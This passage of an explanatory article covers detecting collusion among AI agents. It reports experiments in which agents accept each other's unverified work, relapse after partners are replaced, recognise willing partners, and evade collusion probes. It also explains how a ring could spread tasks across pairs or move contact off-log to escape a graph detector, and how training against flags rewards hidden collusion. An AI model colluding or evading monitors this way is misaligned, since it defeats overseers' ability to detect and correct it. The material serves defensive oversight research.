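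When the rewards continued, the newcomers learned to accept unverified work too. Within five rounds, both agents were again accepting each other's unverified work in 15 of 30 runs with one model, 15 of 15 with another and 13 of 15 with the third. Pairs of two fresh agents did so in 2 of 15, 15 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. No pair relapsed in the first round after the replacement, so an overseer who checked only that round would have concluded that the separation had worked.

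The results for fresh pairs help with the fourth row of the table. If new partners start approving faults, the overseer should compare them with pairs that have never met A or B. With one of Cahyono's models, every fresh pair started approving faults anyway, so the cause was the rewards and the impossible rule rather than influence from other agents.

A new partner might also have been willing to collude from the start. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that agents can recognise willing partners from clues in ordinary public discussion, sometimes without any instruction to signal. Monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges.

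To find out whether A's behaviour comes from its history, the overseer can test a copy of A with its memory erased. In Cahyono's experiment, erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every history once the rewards had stopped, but erasing only part of the memory usually didn't. The most reliable remedy was to repair the channel so that complete logs would fit. Agents that had been colluding then read the logs and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Deducting points for unverified approvals had no significant effect.

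These results come from a game with a rule that the agents couldn't satisfy, and accepting unverified work is a mild harm. A ring that gains from serious damage might react differently to being separated.

### What a wrong flag costs

If every flag led to a suspension, the overseer in the opening example would suspend 100 innocent groups to stop eight rings. With five agents in each group and no overlap, that is 500 innocent agents.

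The mistakes would mostly affect agents that work well together. Separating a coding agent from the testing agent that knows its usual errors could let more faults through than the suspected collusion did. A flag can also harm people, because investigators may have to read private messages, and a company whose agents are suspected may lose customers. *Who Else Is In?* argues for testing whether detectors routinely flag legitimate collaboration.

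A graph flag alone justifies little more than reading some transcripts and testing copies of the agents. Suspending the agents or accusing the company that operates them should wait for evidence of both harm and contact between the agents.

### Training agents to avoid flags

If a developer penalises agents during training whenever the detector flags them, agents can avoid the penalty either by not colluding or by colluding in a way that the graph doesn't show, and training rewards both equally.

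In the earlier log of 1,000 agents, a pair must share ten tasks to be flagged, and an innocent pair shares one on average. Two agents that arrange 20 harmful tasks together easily exceed that threshold. If a ring of five spreads the same 20 tasks evenly over its ten pairs, each pair has two extra tasks, or about three in all. About 8% of innocent pairs share at least that many, so the ring's pairs are hard to tell from innocent ones, even though the ring does as much harm as the two agents. Agents could also move their contact to a channel outside the log, as the July agents did for other reasons.

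No experiment has yet trained agents against a co-involvement graph, but there is evidence from other monitors. Rose and colleagues cite work showing that monitoring a model's written reasoning becomes fragile under optimisation pressure. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, telling colluders about the probe and asking them to evade it cut the share of attempts caught from 87% to 55%. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss, but those agents had not been trained to evade it.

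A company can create the same pressure without meaning to. If it retires every agent the detector flags and copies the rest, the remaining agents will include any whose collusion the detector misses. Honest agents may also learn to avoid partners they work well with.

It would be safer to penalise the harm itself, such as approving a planted fault, whoever the agent's partner was. The developer should use the graph detector only for audits, not for training or for choosing which agents to copy.
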